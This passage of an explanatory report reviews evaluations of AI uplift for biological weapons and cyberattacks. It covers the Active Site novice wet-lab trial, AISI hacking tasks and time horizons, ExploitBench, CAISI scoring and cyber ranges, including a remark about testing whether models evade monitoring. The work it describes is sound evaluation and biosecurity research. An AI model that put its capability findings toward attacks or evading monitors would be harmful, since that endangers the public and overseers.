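The comparison with biologists is less convincing. Liu and colleagues required the biologists to have at least two years of Python programming experience, but several still made coding errors. Biologists would normally do some of the tasks by hand or with specialised design software. The models may therefore have outperformed the biologists partly because they are better at programming. The researchers recommend that future studies let specialists use their usual tools.

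The right comparison group also depends on the question. Comparing a model with specialists working alone is a reasonable way to judge whether it could replace an expert adviser, but not to measure uplift, which is how much the model helps its user. A novice can gain a great deal from a model that is worse than every virologist, if it is right about the novice's problem. Even if a model beats most virologists, it may add little for an experienced virologist who struggles with the same questions it does.

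### From answers to laboratory work

These results show that expert knowledge of biology is no longer scarce. Someone who cannot consult a virologist can now ask a model that answers virology questions better than most virologists do. Novices get only part of that benefit, but with mid-2025 models they already outscore specialists on some tests.

Good results on written tests don't show that someone could do the laboratory work, which also takes equipment, materials and manual skill. A written test clearly describes the problem, whereas a beginner in a laboratory may not notice that anything has gone wrong. Pencharz and colleagues add that written plans involve no trial and error, so they are unsure whether a model's score on plans indicates how much it would help in a laboratory. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reports a laboratory trial with 153 novices,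 in which AI gave no statistically significant advantage in completing the core tasks.

Researchers disagree about how much this gap matters. In *When AI outgrows our best scientists*, Donoughe says SecureBio has found that scientists tend to overestimate how hard it is to put their knowledge into words, and concludes that tacit knowledge is a smaller barrier than many believe. Ho and Berg also think sceptics may exaggerate the importance of hands-on skill. But question tests can't settle this disagreement, because they include only problems that someone managed to put into words or pictures.

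Ho and Berg therefore think a model that fails these tests probably adds little risk, while one that passes might add a lot or hardly any. In June 2025 they concluded that the published tests did not provide strong evidence that AI could enable amateurs to make biological weapons. They still thought Anthropic was largely justified in taking extra precautions, because the tests could not rule out this possibility.

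### When models outgrow the test

A further problem is saturation, which occurs when models score so high that a test no longer distinguishes between them. By mid-2025 most of the common public biology tests were saturated, and the virology test was the main exception. In the RAND report *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) used a statistical method to estimate question difficulty and model ability together. They found that many tasks no longer provide useful information, and that recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks that may be more relevant to real risks. An average over all the tasks would hide much of that progress.

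*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) treats a score of about 52% on the virology test as leaving considerable room for improvement. The actual room may be less than 48 points, because SecureBio noticed a few questions on which models consistently disagreed with the official answers. If the models are right, the test marks correct answers to those questions as wrong. The test is also no longer useful for ranking models against the virologists who took it, because the best models now outscore all of them.

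Harder questions will help for a while, and SecureBio has announced a successor to the virology test. But specialists can't write a reliable answer key for problems they can't solve. Donoughe suggests asking models to predict the results of new experiments, so that the experiment provides the answer. He acknowledges that this would not work for judging new ideas or theories, whose value may take years to become clear.

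## Does AI help beginners do the work in a laboratory?

The best public evidence comes from one trial run by Active Site, a research nonprofit, in Massachusetts in the summer of 2025. Beginners with AI were no more likely to finish the full set of core tasks than beginners with only the internet, although they did slightly better on most individual tasks. Very few people in either group finished the full set, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. The models it tested are now more than a year old.

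### How Active Site ran the trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which Active Site recruited 153 people from the Boston area, none with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main laboratory techniques. About four in five were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. Over eight weeks they could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory that already had the equipment and materials they needed.

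Each participant worked alone on five tasks that together represented the laboratory work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus used in the trial cannot replicate by itself. Active Site told participants what to achieve but not how, and let them try as often as they liked.

Everyone took a four-hour course on using AI. An independent statistician then randomly assigned 77 people to work with AI and the internet, and 76 to work with the internet alone. The AI group could use any of the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The internet group could search, watch videos and read forums, but Active Site blocked AI tools, including the AI summaries on search pages. Four people in that group later admitted to using AI occasionally, but leaving them out did not change any conclusion. Neither group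 could ask another person for help or study the tasks outside the sessions.

The team pre-registered the trial, recording its main outcome measure before the work began so that it could not choose a more flattering one later. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them, though participants knew their own group, as they must in any study of this kind. After the trial, the team lowered the pass mark for one of the core tasks, but it did so before learning who had been in which group. One of the funders, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, had a seat on the advisory board but no authority over the design.

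### What the trial found

The main measure was whether people succeeded at all three core tasks. Four of the 77 with AI did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). If AI made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to AI about 76% of the time (P = 0.759).

The AI group had the higher success rate on four of the five tasks:

| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI |
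|---|---|---|
| Handling very small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 78% | 82% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing the virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 7% | 10% |

None of these differences was statistically significant across all participants. The difference for growing cells came closest (P = 0.059), and the AI group also completed that task about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 80% of those with AI succeeded at growing cells, compared with 63% of those without, a significant difference (P = 0.025). This result is weaker evidence than the main one because one of several comparisons may show a difference by luck, and leaving out people who stopped attending can make the two groups less alike.

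In a post hoc analysis, Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplies a novice's chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit is most likely, but AI might reduce the chance of success by about a quarter, or might more than double it. They estimated an 85.5% probability that AI provides some benefit.

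People with AI also tended to get further before they stopped. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and a larger share of the AI group than of the group without AI completed the step in 21 cases. (Active Site's summary counts 16 of 17.) This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the steps follow one another and involve the same people. A few participants who started well could put their group ahead for a whole sequence. Still, someone who has got further in eight weeks may be more likely to finish if given longer.

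### Why "no significant difference" does not mean "no effect"

Active Site planned the trial on the assumption that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would finish the core tasks. With 75 people per group, the trial would very likely have detected a gap that large. But only nine of the 153 participants finished. If two more people in the AI group had finished, that group would have been ahead of the internet group.

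A trial's power is its chance of detecting an effect that really exists. Hong and colleagues calculated that their trial had only about 36% power to detect AI doubling the odds of finishing, which would raise the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%. If AI had tripled the odds, raising the rate to about 17%, the trial would still have missed the effect about a quarter of the time.

The AI group's completion rate was 0.79 times that of the internet group, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. If the internet group's true rate is 6.6%, the AI group's could be anywhere from 1.6% to 17%. The result is therefore strong evidence against the 40% that Active Site had planned for, but it leaves largely open whether AI helps somewhat, has no effect or hinders beginners.

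The completion rates do not measure how many novices could build a weapon. Active Site made success easier than it would be in reality by supplying the materials and the laboratory, simplifying some of the work, and letting people do each task without using the product of the previous one. However, a real attacker could take longer than eight weeks, study at home and ask other people for help.

### What the experts had expected

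Before the results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them: 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median forecast was 12% for the internet group and 27% for the AI group.

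The superforecasters came closest, with medians of 8% and 16%. The virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%. Few virologists took part, so the differences between the groups of forecasters are uncertain. The virologists greatly overestimated what beginners could do with the internet alone, so their error was not mainly about AI. They may have forgotten how hard the work was when they started.

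The result changed the forecasters' views of the danger only slightly. They had also estimated the chance that people would, by accident or on purpose, cause a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Of the 65 who answered again after seeing the trial's results, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

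Parry and colleagues then asked the forecasters about an imaginary repeat of the trial in which 25% of the AI group finished, compared with 5% of the internet group. The forecasters' median estimate of the outbreak risk rose to 0.7%. This imagined fivefold gain roughly doubled the estimate, presumably because they think an attacker also needs many things that the trial did not measure.

The forecasters did not expect such a result soon. They predicted that 7% of the AI group would finish if the study were repeated with newer models in 2026, and 11% if it were repeated in 2030. These predictions may be too low, because models' scores on written tests have risen faster than most forecasters expected, as Parry and colleagues note.

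### Why AI helped less than written tests suggested

In the Scale AI and SecureBio study, similar models greatly improved novices' accuracy on computer-based tasks. Hong and colleagues offer two explanations for the much smaller effect in the laboratory. First, experts write the questions in most biology tests and use the correct technical terms, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or be able to recognise a wrong answer. Second, novices may use the models poorly.

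The records of how people used AI give some support to both. Participants in the AI group sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but 40% of them never uploaded a picture, even though the models could interpret photographs of an experiment. Some hardly used the models at all. But heavier users were not clearly more successful at growing cells, the only core task with enough successes to check. So if poor use was the main problem, using the models more did not solve it.

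Between the second week and the last, participants with AI also came to think it had helped them less, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

The models' mistakes were part of the problem, and a later study suggests they were a larger part than the trial's first analysis indicated. Researchers from SecureBio and RAND reviewed the participants' laboratory notebooks and their conversations with the models. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports that the models often gave wrong advice.

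For one of the core tasks, the notebooks showed that only 29 people in the AI group had a workable plan on their last attempt. The original analysis implied that 56 had begun the bench work with one. Since only 12 people succeeded, that implied a success rate at the bench of 21% and made lack of manual skill seem to be the main obstacle. Based on the notebooks, the rate could have been as high as 41% (12 out of 29), about twice the original figure.

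This shows that the trial's low success rate reflects more than the difficulty of the manual work. It does not prove that better advice would have doubled the number of successes, because people who arrived at a workable plan may also have been more careful at the bench, and some of the others would have failed there anyway.

Rodriguez and colleagues also report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes and handle badly written questions better. A repeat of the trial might therefore find a larger benefit even if the participants were no more skilful. The size of the increase would depend on what happens once people with good advice start the physical work, which researchers cannot learn from reading old conversations.

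### The Los Alamos pilot and AISI's studies

The pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory was much smaller. Romero-Severson and colleagues asked ten employees with no laboratory experience to carry out a common three-day procedure with bacteria. Five had the internet and OpenAI's o1 model, and five had only the internet. On the first attempt, three of the five with AI finished, compared with one of the five without.

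With groups this small, the AI group would have at least that big a lead by chance about a quarter of the time. Everyone who failed could try again, and four of the five people with AI had finished after two attempts. The paper says three of the five people in the internet group finished in total, but its results for the separate attempts add up to only two. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, so the figures do not show what either group could have done without that help.

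The researchers say the results are consistent with a benefit from AI but are too few to establish one. They concluded that the procedure was too easy for AI to make much difference, because people without AI could mostly complete it with that help. Active Site's core tasks, by contrast, were so hard that hardly anyone finished them, with or without AI.

Romero-Severson and colleagues doubt that studies of this kind can rely on statistical significance. They recommend dividing the work into segments that people can attempt even after failing an earlier one, measuring success at each, and closely observing how people use the AI. They observed that some participants found the model's answers so detailed that reading them slowed the work down, a problem that a simple count of successes would have missed. *Press the Red Button, Dave* (2026), a commentary on the pilot, also recommends recording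 where AI helps, distracts people or causes new errors. It calls for larger studies too, because observation alone cannot show how big the benefit is.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has also done laboratory studies, but has published little about them. In its trends report, it wrote that novices with AI could succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and that heavier users succeeded more often. In Active Site's trial, however, heavier use did not clearly predict success. Readers cannot tell whether the two findings conflict without figures or a description of AISI's tasks. AISI said it hoped to release more of these results later.

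### Can AI teach tacit knowledge?

People who doubt that AI will help novices much often point to tacit knowledge. Olvera, in *Tacit Knowledge*, argues that laboratory skill comes from hands-on mentoring, not from reading the whole internet. Delicate procedures depend on muscle memory and on knowing how things should look or feel. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026) adds the many small decisions that scientists make at the bench and never write up. A model can learn little of this knowledge from text if nobody has written it down.

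The opposing view is that much of this skill is either basic or can be taught remotely. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) draw on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience at SecureBio. They argue that the simplest route to misuse requires only foundational laboratory skills, so biosecurity professionals risk relying too heavily on attackers' inexperience. Revill and Jefferson argue that information and communications technology has already partly eroded tacit knowledge as a barrier. AI could continue that process by coaching novices. Unlike a textbook, a model can respond when an experiment fails, so a novice can describe the failure or send a photograph, and then try again.

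The two sides partly mean different things by "tacit knowledge," which covers both manual skill and unpublished tricks that a model could explain in a sentence. Recognizing unhealthy cells by sight falls in between, because a model could perhaps help identify them from pictures.

Active Site's trial provides some evidence for both sides. Sceptics can point out that most people failed the harder tasks, and that both groups preferred videos to any AI model. Hong and colleagues suggest that a demonstration may teach skills such as keeping samples uncontaminated better than text does. Sending more pictures to the models did not clearly improve people's results.

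More than half of the internet group learned to grow human cells without a teacher or AI. Active Site had expected this to be difficult because scientists usually learn it from a mentor. A motivated beginner with videos, free materials and time to practise can therefore acquire at least some tacit knowledge. This weakens the case for inexperience as a safeguard, even when beginners don't use AI.

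The wrong advice that Rodriguez and colleagues found also makes the sceptics' reading of the low success rates less certain, since people who follow a bad plan will fail however skilled they are. This evidence does not show that AI is a good coach. The trial compared AI with the internet, and people in both groups could practise, so they may have learned most of what they did through practice.

A novice might also have machines or other people do the manual work. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary on the Active Site trial and the Scale AI and SecureBio study, points out that neither tested a novice who designs an experiment with AI and has trained staff or an automated laboratory carry it out. Such a novice would avoid most of the difficulties in Active Site's laboratory.

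There is little evidence so far on how much a laboratory run by AI agents would help beginners. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University in which AI agents turn plain-language requests into experiments. People still built the laboratory, prepared and restocked its materials, and dealt with some equipment failures. The person requesting an experiment needs less skill, but AutoDNA still depends on the skill of the people who run it. Turner notes that its developers did not show that novices could use it for dangerous work or measure how much it would help them.

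### Are novices the right people to study?

Some critics think trials like Active Site's recruit the wrong people. Many past attackers had training. Seiichi Endo of Aum Shinrikyo was a virologist, and the FBI concluded that a US Army biodefence researcher carried out the 2001 anthrax attacks. Trained people also know what to ask and can recognise a bad answer, so they may benefit from a new model well before novices do. On this view, by the time a trial detects a benefit for novices, AI may have been helping more dangerous people for years.

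But there are far more novices than trained biologists, so AI can add more risk overall through novices even if it helps each of them much less. Suppose there are 1,000 untrained people for every trained biologist, and the same small share of each group wants to cause an outbreak. If AI raises a trained person's chance of success by 5 percentage points, it needs to raise a novice's by only 0.005 percentage points to add the same total risk.

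No trial of practical size could detect a change of 0.005 points, so a finding of "no significant difference" among novices can't show which group matters more. The arithmetic also depends on two doubtful assumptions: that intent is equally common in the two groups, and that help with the early stages of an attack benefits even novices who have no realistic way to complete the later ones.

Active Site's data provide little evidence about how AI affects trained people. Hong and colleagues found no sign that biology experience changed AI's effect on how well participants grew cells, but all the participants were beginners at laboratory work, so the range of experience was narrow. The researchers suggest that expertise could explain why other studies have found AI useful to trained scientists. No public trial appears to have tested trained biologists in the laboratory with and without AI.

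Such a trial would be difficult to run, for reasons that a senior author on the Active Site trial explained in a post for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Experts are harder to recruit than novices. If they are doing original research, success is harder to define than for an established procedure, and dangerous research needs closer oversight.

Experts also differ from one another much more than beginners do. Researchers could remove those differences from the comparison by having each expert do one task with AI and another without it. But the two tasks would have to be equally hard, and experts might apply what they learned in the first to the second.

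The critics are therefore right that a small benefit to novices does not imply a small risk from AI. That is a reason to study trained people as well, but trials of novices are still useful. Estimating what AI adds for novices requires knowing what they can do with the internet alone, and experts disagreed widely about that before Active Site's trial.

### What such trials cost and what they are good for

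The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant. The total is within the range for written tests. The METR post estimates that the Virology Capabilities Test cost $0.4 million and LAB-Bench, another biology test, $2.9 million. Written tests are cheaper in the long run because testers can rerun them on each new model, but the post notes that models now outscore experts on most of these tests within months.

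Finding staff for the trial was harder than finding money. Four people worked on it full-time for more than a year, designing and piloting the tasks, obtaining ethical approval and recruiting participants. Repeating the trial should take less time now that the method exists. Letting participants use an additional model would also cost little, because most costs are fixed.

A more serious problem is that trials take too long. A company usually has days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, which is too short for an eight-week trial. Four new leading models came out during Active Site's trial. Participants in the AI group could use GPT-5 for only about the last two weeks and Claude Opus 4.1 for only the last five days. Active Site published the results six months after the trial ended.

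The METR author therefore suggests running trials on a separate schedule, perhaps twice a year, to check what the written tests mean. Developers would still use written tests for each new model. If a trial later showed that models with a certain score gave real help in the laboratory, developers could strengthen their safeguards.

This plan works only if the developer can still strengthen the safeguards after release, so it does not suit open-weight models. The stronger safeguards must also be ready. The METR author thinks companies should build and test them before a trial shows they are necessary, because good ones take months to develop.

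A trial's result depends on how well its participants use AI as well as on how good the AI is. People with more practice, or with software that makes the models easier to use, might get more out of the same model. The METR author therefore regards trials as one source of evidence among several, though perhaps the most important. The author also thinks Active Site's result should lower most experts' estimates of the risk from mid-2025 models.

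It is still unclear whether newer models help beginners do laboratory work. Active Site says it is committed to repeating its trial, but there appear to be no results yet from a newer randomised laboratory trial of novices. In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues were still using the 2025 data and left the effect of stronger models to future studies.

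## What do short hacking tasks measure?

Short hacking tasks measure whether a model can find or exploit a weakness that a tester has put in front of it. They need no volunteers or laboratory, so testers can run hundreds of attempts on a new model in the days before its release. Scores have risen so fast that the best models now solve nearly every task in some of these tests.

### AISI's tasks and their levels

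According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI had 95 capture-the-flag tasks in the spring of 2026 and built the harder ones with two security companies, Crystal Peak Security and Irregular. The tasks cover skills such as attacking websites, breaking encryption and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code).

AISI grades each task by how much experience a person would typically need to solve it. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the four levels and counts the tasks in a 70-task subset that AISI uses for comparisons over time:

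| Level | Who could typically solve it | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | Someone with a technical background but little security experience | 18 |
| Apprentice | Someone with 1 to 3 years in cybersecurity | 25 |
| Practitioner | Someone with 3 to 10 years | 19 |
| Expert | Someone with more than 10 years | 8 |

In late 2023, the best models succeeded at apprentice-level tasks less than 9% of the time, according to a trends report from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Two years later, they succeeded half the time. No model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025. In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at expert-level tasks 73% of the time.

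The expert scores may rest on very few tasks. If a model makes five attempts at each of eight tasks, one extra success adds 2.5 percentage points. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% on the expert tasks and Mythos Preview 68.6%, so with that many attempts GPT-5.5's lead would be about one success. Mythos Preview had scored 73% in the April report, which is another reason not to read much into a few points. But GPT-5.4, an earlier OpenAI model, scored 52.4%, which is too far behind for one lucky attempt to explain.

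Scores also depend on how AISI runs the test. In April it allowed 50 million tokens per attempt at practitioner and expert tasks, 20 times the 2.5 million it allowed for easier ones. If earlier models had the lower limit on expert tasks too, part of the rise in scores came from the higher limit. The scaffold, the software through which a model uses tools and organises its work, also affects scores. After AISI once spent two weeks improving a scaffold, the same model's success rate rose by nearly 10 percentage points, and it needed only about 13% as many tokens to reach a 25% success rate.

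### How a time horizon works

Four levels are too coarse to show how fast models are improving. AISI therefore also estimates each model's time horizon, the length of task, in human expert time, that the model completes at a stated success rate. It uses a method from METR, and AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains how it applies the method to hacking tasks:

1. AISI estimates how long each task would take a human expert. It timed people on just over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest.
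2. Each model attempts the tasks, with at most 2.5 million tokens per task, and AISI records how often it succeeds.
3. AISI uses these results to fit a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the length of the task.
4. It reads off the length at which the chance of success is 80%.

Suppose that a model's odds of success halve whenever the length of the task doubles, and that it has an even chance at a task that takes an expert one hour. At 30 minutes its odds are 2 to 1, a 67% chance, and at 15 minutes they are 4 to 1, or 80%. As a formula, with t for the expert's time in minutes:

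chance of success = 1 / (1 + t/60)

This imaginary model has a horizon of an hour at 50% success and 15 minutes at 80%. Horizons are therefore comparable only if they use the same success rate.

AISI gives the example of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which has an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. This means AISI would expect the model, given 2.5 million tokens per task, to complete four in five hacking tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, if those tasks resemble the ones in AISI's suite.

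The 16 minutes is how long the expert takes, and the model may take more or less time. It also doesn't measure how long the model can work unattended, a confusion that *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of coding agents, warns against. AISI also notes that models fail at some tasks that people finish quickly, and easily complete others that people find hard. An 80% average success rate on 16-minute tasks can therefore include some that the model always completes and others that it never does.

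### How fast the horizon has grown

To estimate the pace of progress, AISI fits an exponential curve to the horizons of the most capable models at each date. In November 2025 it estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it cut the estimate to 4.7 months. Over a year, a 16-minute horizon would grow to about 45 minutes at the slower rate and about 94 minutes at the faster one.

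This revision probably means that progress since late 2024 has been faster than the average since 2023. It does not show that progress suddenly sped up between November and February, because the two figures cover different periods. The eight-month figure in AISI's trends report covered progress since early 2023, whereas the newer figure counts only from late 2024, when developers began releasing reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer.

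The newer estimate does not depend on any single model. When AISI left out one model at a time, the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's results on software tasks. This agreement is reassuring because the tasks differ, but the results are not fully independent because many of the leading models the two organisations tested were similar.

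Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. AISI says it is unclear whether their results are an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend, and its tasks are poorly suited to determining which.

### Where the time horizon stops working

Only six of AISI's tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12 hours. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 completed five of them on every attempt, and it did the same on the sixth once AISI removed the token limit.

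To find the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 80%, testers need tasks that it sometimes fails. If it passes all the longest ones, its horizon could be slightly longer than those tasks or far longer. The estimates for both models therefore have very high upper limits. *The Customer Is the Builder* handles a similar problem with software tasks by excluding any model whose 50% horizon exceeds 16 hours. That avoids doubtful estimates but removes the newest and strongest models from the trend.

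The human timings add more uncertainty. If AISI overestimated the expert time for every task by a factor of two, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would not change. Errors that differ between short and long tasks are more serious, because they can make progress look faster or slower than it is. AISI has only a few human timings for its six longest tasks, so this kind of error is hard to rule out.

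AISI keeps its limit of 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare new models with old ones. Without the limit, success rates are so high that AISI cannot calculate a horizon. But the limit makes models look weaker than they are. AISI says that recent models benefit most from higher limits, so the published trend may also understate how fast models have improved.

### What ExploitBench scores

Pass-or-fail tasks don't measure partial progress. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) instead measures how far a model gets towards taking control of software. It uses 41 real flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs code from web pages, with the software's normal defences left on.

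The model receives the vulnerable software and the fix for the flaw, which shows where the flaw is. It has 300 turns, each with a round of thinking and one action. An automatic grader checks for 16 milestones, which start with running the faulty code and crashing the software and end with full control, meaning running code of the attacker's choice.

In May 2026 the eight publicly available models that Lee and Brumley tested nearly always reached the faulty code. None achieved full control in the main test, so a pass-or-fail test would have scored all eight at zero. The milestones showed large differences between them. For example, GPT-5.5 triggered 27 of the flaws, while Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, triggered only five. Mythos Preview, which was not publicly available, achieved full control using 18 of the flaws.

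These counts include everything a model achieved in at least one of three attempts, so they measure its best performance more than its reliability. Mythos Preview achieved full control using 18 of the flaws, typically in two of the three attempts at each.

Lee and Brumley also tested the models with automated prompts during the task, for instance to continue when a model stopped early. With these prompts, GPT-5.5 used 22 flaws to gain at least limited control over the target software's memory, up from 13 without them. Gemini 3.1 Pro's count fell from 16 to 8, and technical failures ended many more of its attempts early. When GPT-5.5 worked through OpenAI's own coding tool, it achieved full control once. The same model can therefore get different scores under different reasonable test procedures.

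CAISI also uses ExploitBench and reports the percentage of available milestones that a model reaches. Early milestones count toward this score, so a model can score 50% without half of its attacks succeeding. GPT-5.5 scored 40.7% in CAISI's test, though it never achieved full control in Lee and Brumley's main test.

### How CAISI combines different tests

Different hacking tests can give different impressions of the same models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), which came out in July, a month after the first reports that officials had told CAISI to pause publication, compares several models on ExploitBench and on CTF-Archive, a set of 285 difficult capture-the-flag tasks:

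| Model | CTF-Archive | ExploitBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 70.5% | 40.7% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 65.6% | 57.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 48.4% | 38.1% |
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | 39.3% | 21.4% |

On CTF-Archive alone, the two models would look about equal, because GPT-5.5's lead over Mythos Preview is small enough to be due to chance. But Mythos Preview looks clearly stronger on ExploitBench, where its lead is much too large to be due to chance.

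CAISI summarises such results in a single score with a method based on item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI explains that it treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. A statistical model estimates each AI model's ability and each task's difficulty together. The chance of success then depends only on the difference between the two:

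chance of success = 1 / (1 + 10^((difficulty − ability)/400))

A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. A model rated 400 points higher has ten times the odds of success, so it succeeds 91% of the time. On a harder task that the first model completes 10% of the time, the second succeeds 53% of the time. On an easy task, the same gap might raise the success rate only from 90% to 99%.

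CAISI has one scale for hacking tasks and another for overall ability, which also covers software, science, mathematics and abstract reasoning. In May 2026 it gave GPT-5.5 an overall score of 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 800. The 460-point gap means GPT-5.5's odds of completing a given task are about 14 times those of DeepSeek V4 Pro.

This method lets CAISI compare models that have not all taken the same tests. The comparison is less certain when a model has taken only a few. For example, UK AISI / CAISI had to estimate the cyber score of the Chinese model Kimi K3 from ExploitBench alone.

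The method also assumes that one number can describe a model's ability, so if Mythos Preview had ten times GPT-5.5's odds of solving one task, it would have ten times the odds on every other task. The table suggests this assumption is wrong, because Mythos Preview has a large lead on one test and none on the other. A combined score therefore depends partly on which tests CAISI includes and how many tasks of each kind they contain.

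In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) also raise doubts about applying the standard statistical tools for human exams to AI tests. AI tests usually have far more questions and far fewer test-takers, whose abilities may fall into clusters. CAISI used 35 models for its overall scale in May. Its scores conveniently summarize many results, but a reader who cares about one kind of attack will learn more from the separate tests.

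### A perfect score on ExploitBench

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, less than four months after Lee and Brumley published the benchmark. The benchmark is saturated for Astra, so the score doesn't show how much harder a task the model could manage.

OpenAI was also concerned about contamination, which occurs when a model was trained on the test problems or their solutions. This was possible because the flaws were public, and Lee and Brumley had put their test environments and the public models' attempts online. OpenAI therefore built a replacement from 20 serious V8 flaws that had become public more recently. Astra achieved full control much more often than OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and used far fewer tokens. OpenAI ran Astra with the access it gives to approved security users, so customers of the ordinary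 version would probably get less help.

Astra scored 39.0% on the replacement, according to *GPT-6 Astra*, a blog post by the company noze. Memorised answers might explain some of the fall from 100%, but the newer flaws may also be harder. The two scores may also not be comparable, because OpenAI describes the replacement results in terms of full control, whereas ExploitBench scores usually include the earlier milestones. A score of 39% would still leave far more room to measure improvement than a perfect score does.

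Other short tests are close to saturation too. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular reports that Astra solved 20 of 22 self-contained challenges at least once. On Irregular's separate test with real software and hardware, Astra succeeded at 39% of the challenges rated hard and none in the top category. AISI has been building harder simulated networks, but its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two models have already solved the hardest one.

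### What isolated tasks leave out

Short tasks leave out the search for a vulnerable target, because the tester has already chosen one. A real attacker may spend days examining a system that has no usable weakness, and must decide when to give up.

The model also gets unusually clear feedback. Retrieving the hidden data proves its success, and in ExploitBench it can submit its work to the grader an unlimited number of times. Such feedback is fairly realistic for some parts of an attack, because an attacker can practise on a private copy of the same software. It is less realistic once the attacker is inside someone else's network, where nobody confirms that a step has worked.

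Models may also rank differently on short tasks than on long ones. AISI found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 on short tasks, but only as well as the older Claude Opus 4.5 on simulated networks. AISI treats the simulated-network result as weaker evidence because it has few such networks. AISI also could not tell whether GLM-5.2 got stuck because it lacked the hacking skill for a particular step or because it could not keep a long plan going.

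## Can a model complete an attack on a simulated network?

The best models can now complete an attack on a simulated network, even one that its builders tried to make secure. In December 2026, AISI reported that two OpenAI models had taken over its hardest simulated network in every attempt that ran to the end. Before April 2026, no model had completed an attack on a much less secure one. But AISI tested the OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards off, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start.

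### Why AISI built its own networks

A cyber range is a simulated computer network on which testers can run an attack that needs many steps. AISI turned to ranges because hacking puzzles left out too much. Ghanem (2025) explained in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that most puzzles used only Linux servers, whereas companies also run Windows and other systems. A puzzle had at most a handful of machines, all visible to one another, so a model could quickly survey them all. Puzzles were also unlikely to contain serious false trails, and they didn't test whether the model could copy data out of the network or affect a machine in the physical world.

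Much of a real attack is tedious. An intruder has to work out how the network is laid out, and may follow a series of weaknesses that leads nowhere. Few people would do this work for fun, so puzzle designers leave it out. Ghanem thought this work was probably one of the bottlenecks most worth measuring when comparing models with humans.

AISI looked for existing ranges and found none that fully met its needs. Many were for training human security staff. These gave trainees few ways to go wrong and often demonstrated only a single weakness. Others suited the simpler AI systems of the early 2020s. Ghanem said suitable ranges were scarce because people who can build realistic networks are usually busy with defensive work.

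AISI therefore designed its own ranges. Software can generate ranges automatically by combining stock weaknesses, but the parts rarely fit together as they do in a real company, where a document on one machine may describe the layout of another part of the network. AISI also wanted the ranges to be useful to defenders. The logs of an attack show how far the model got and what an AI intruder's activity looks like to a defender.

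Ghanem said he would first want to check whether a model could avoid a company's monitoring. AISI's first two ranges could not test this because they had no defenders or defensive software. They also started with the attacker already having access. AISI had cut back its studies of deceptive emails, a common way to gain access, because it thought there was already good evidence of the risk.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

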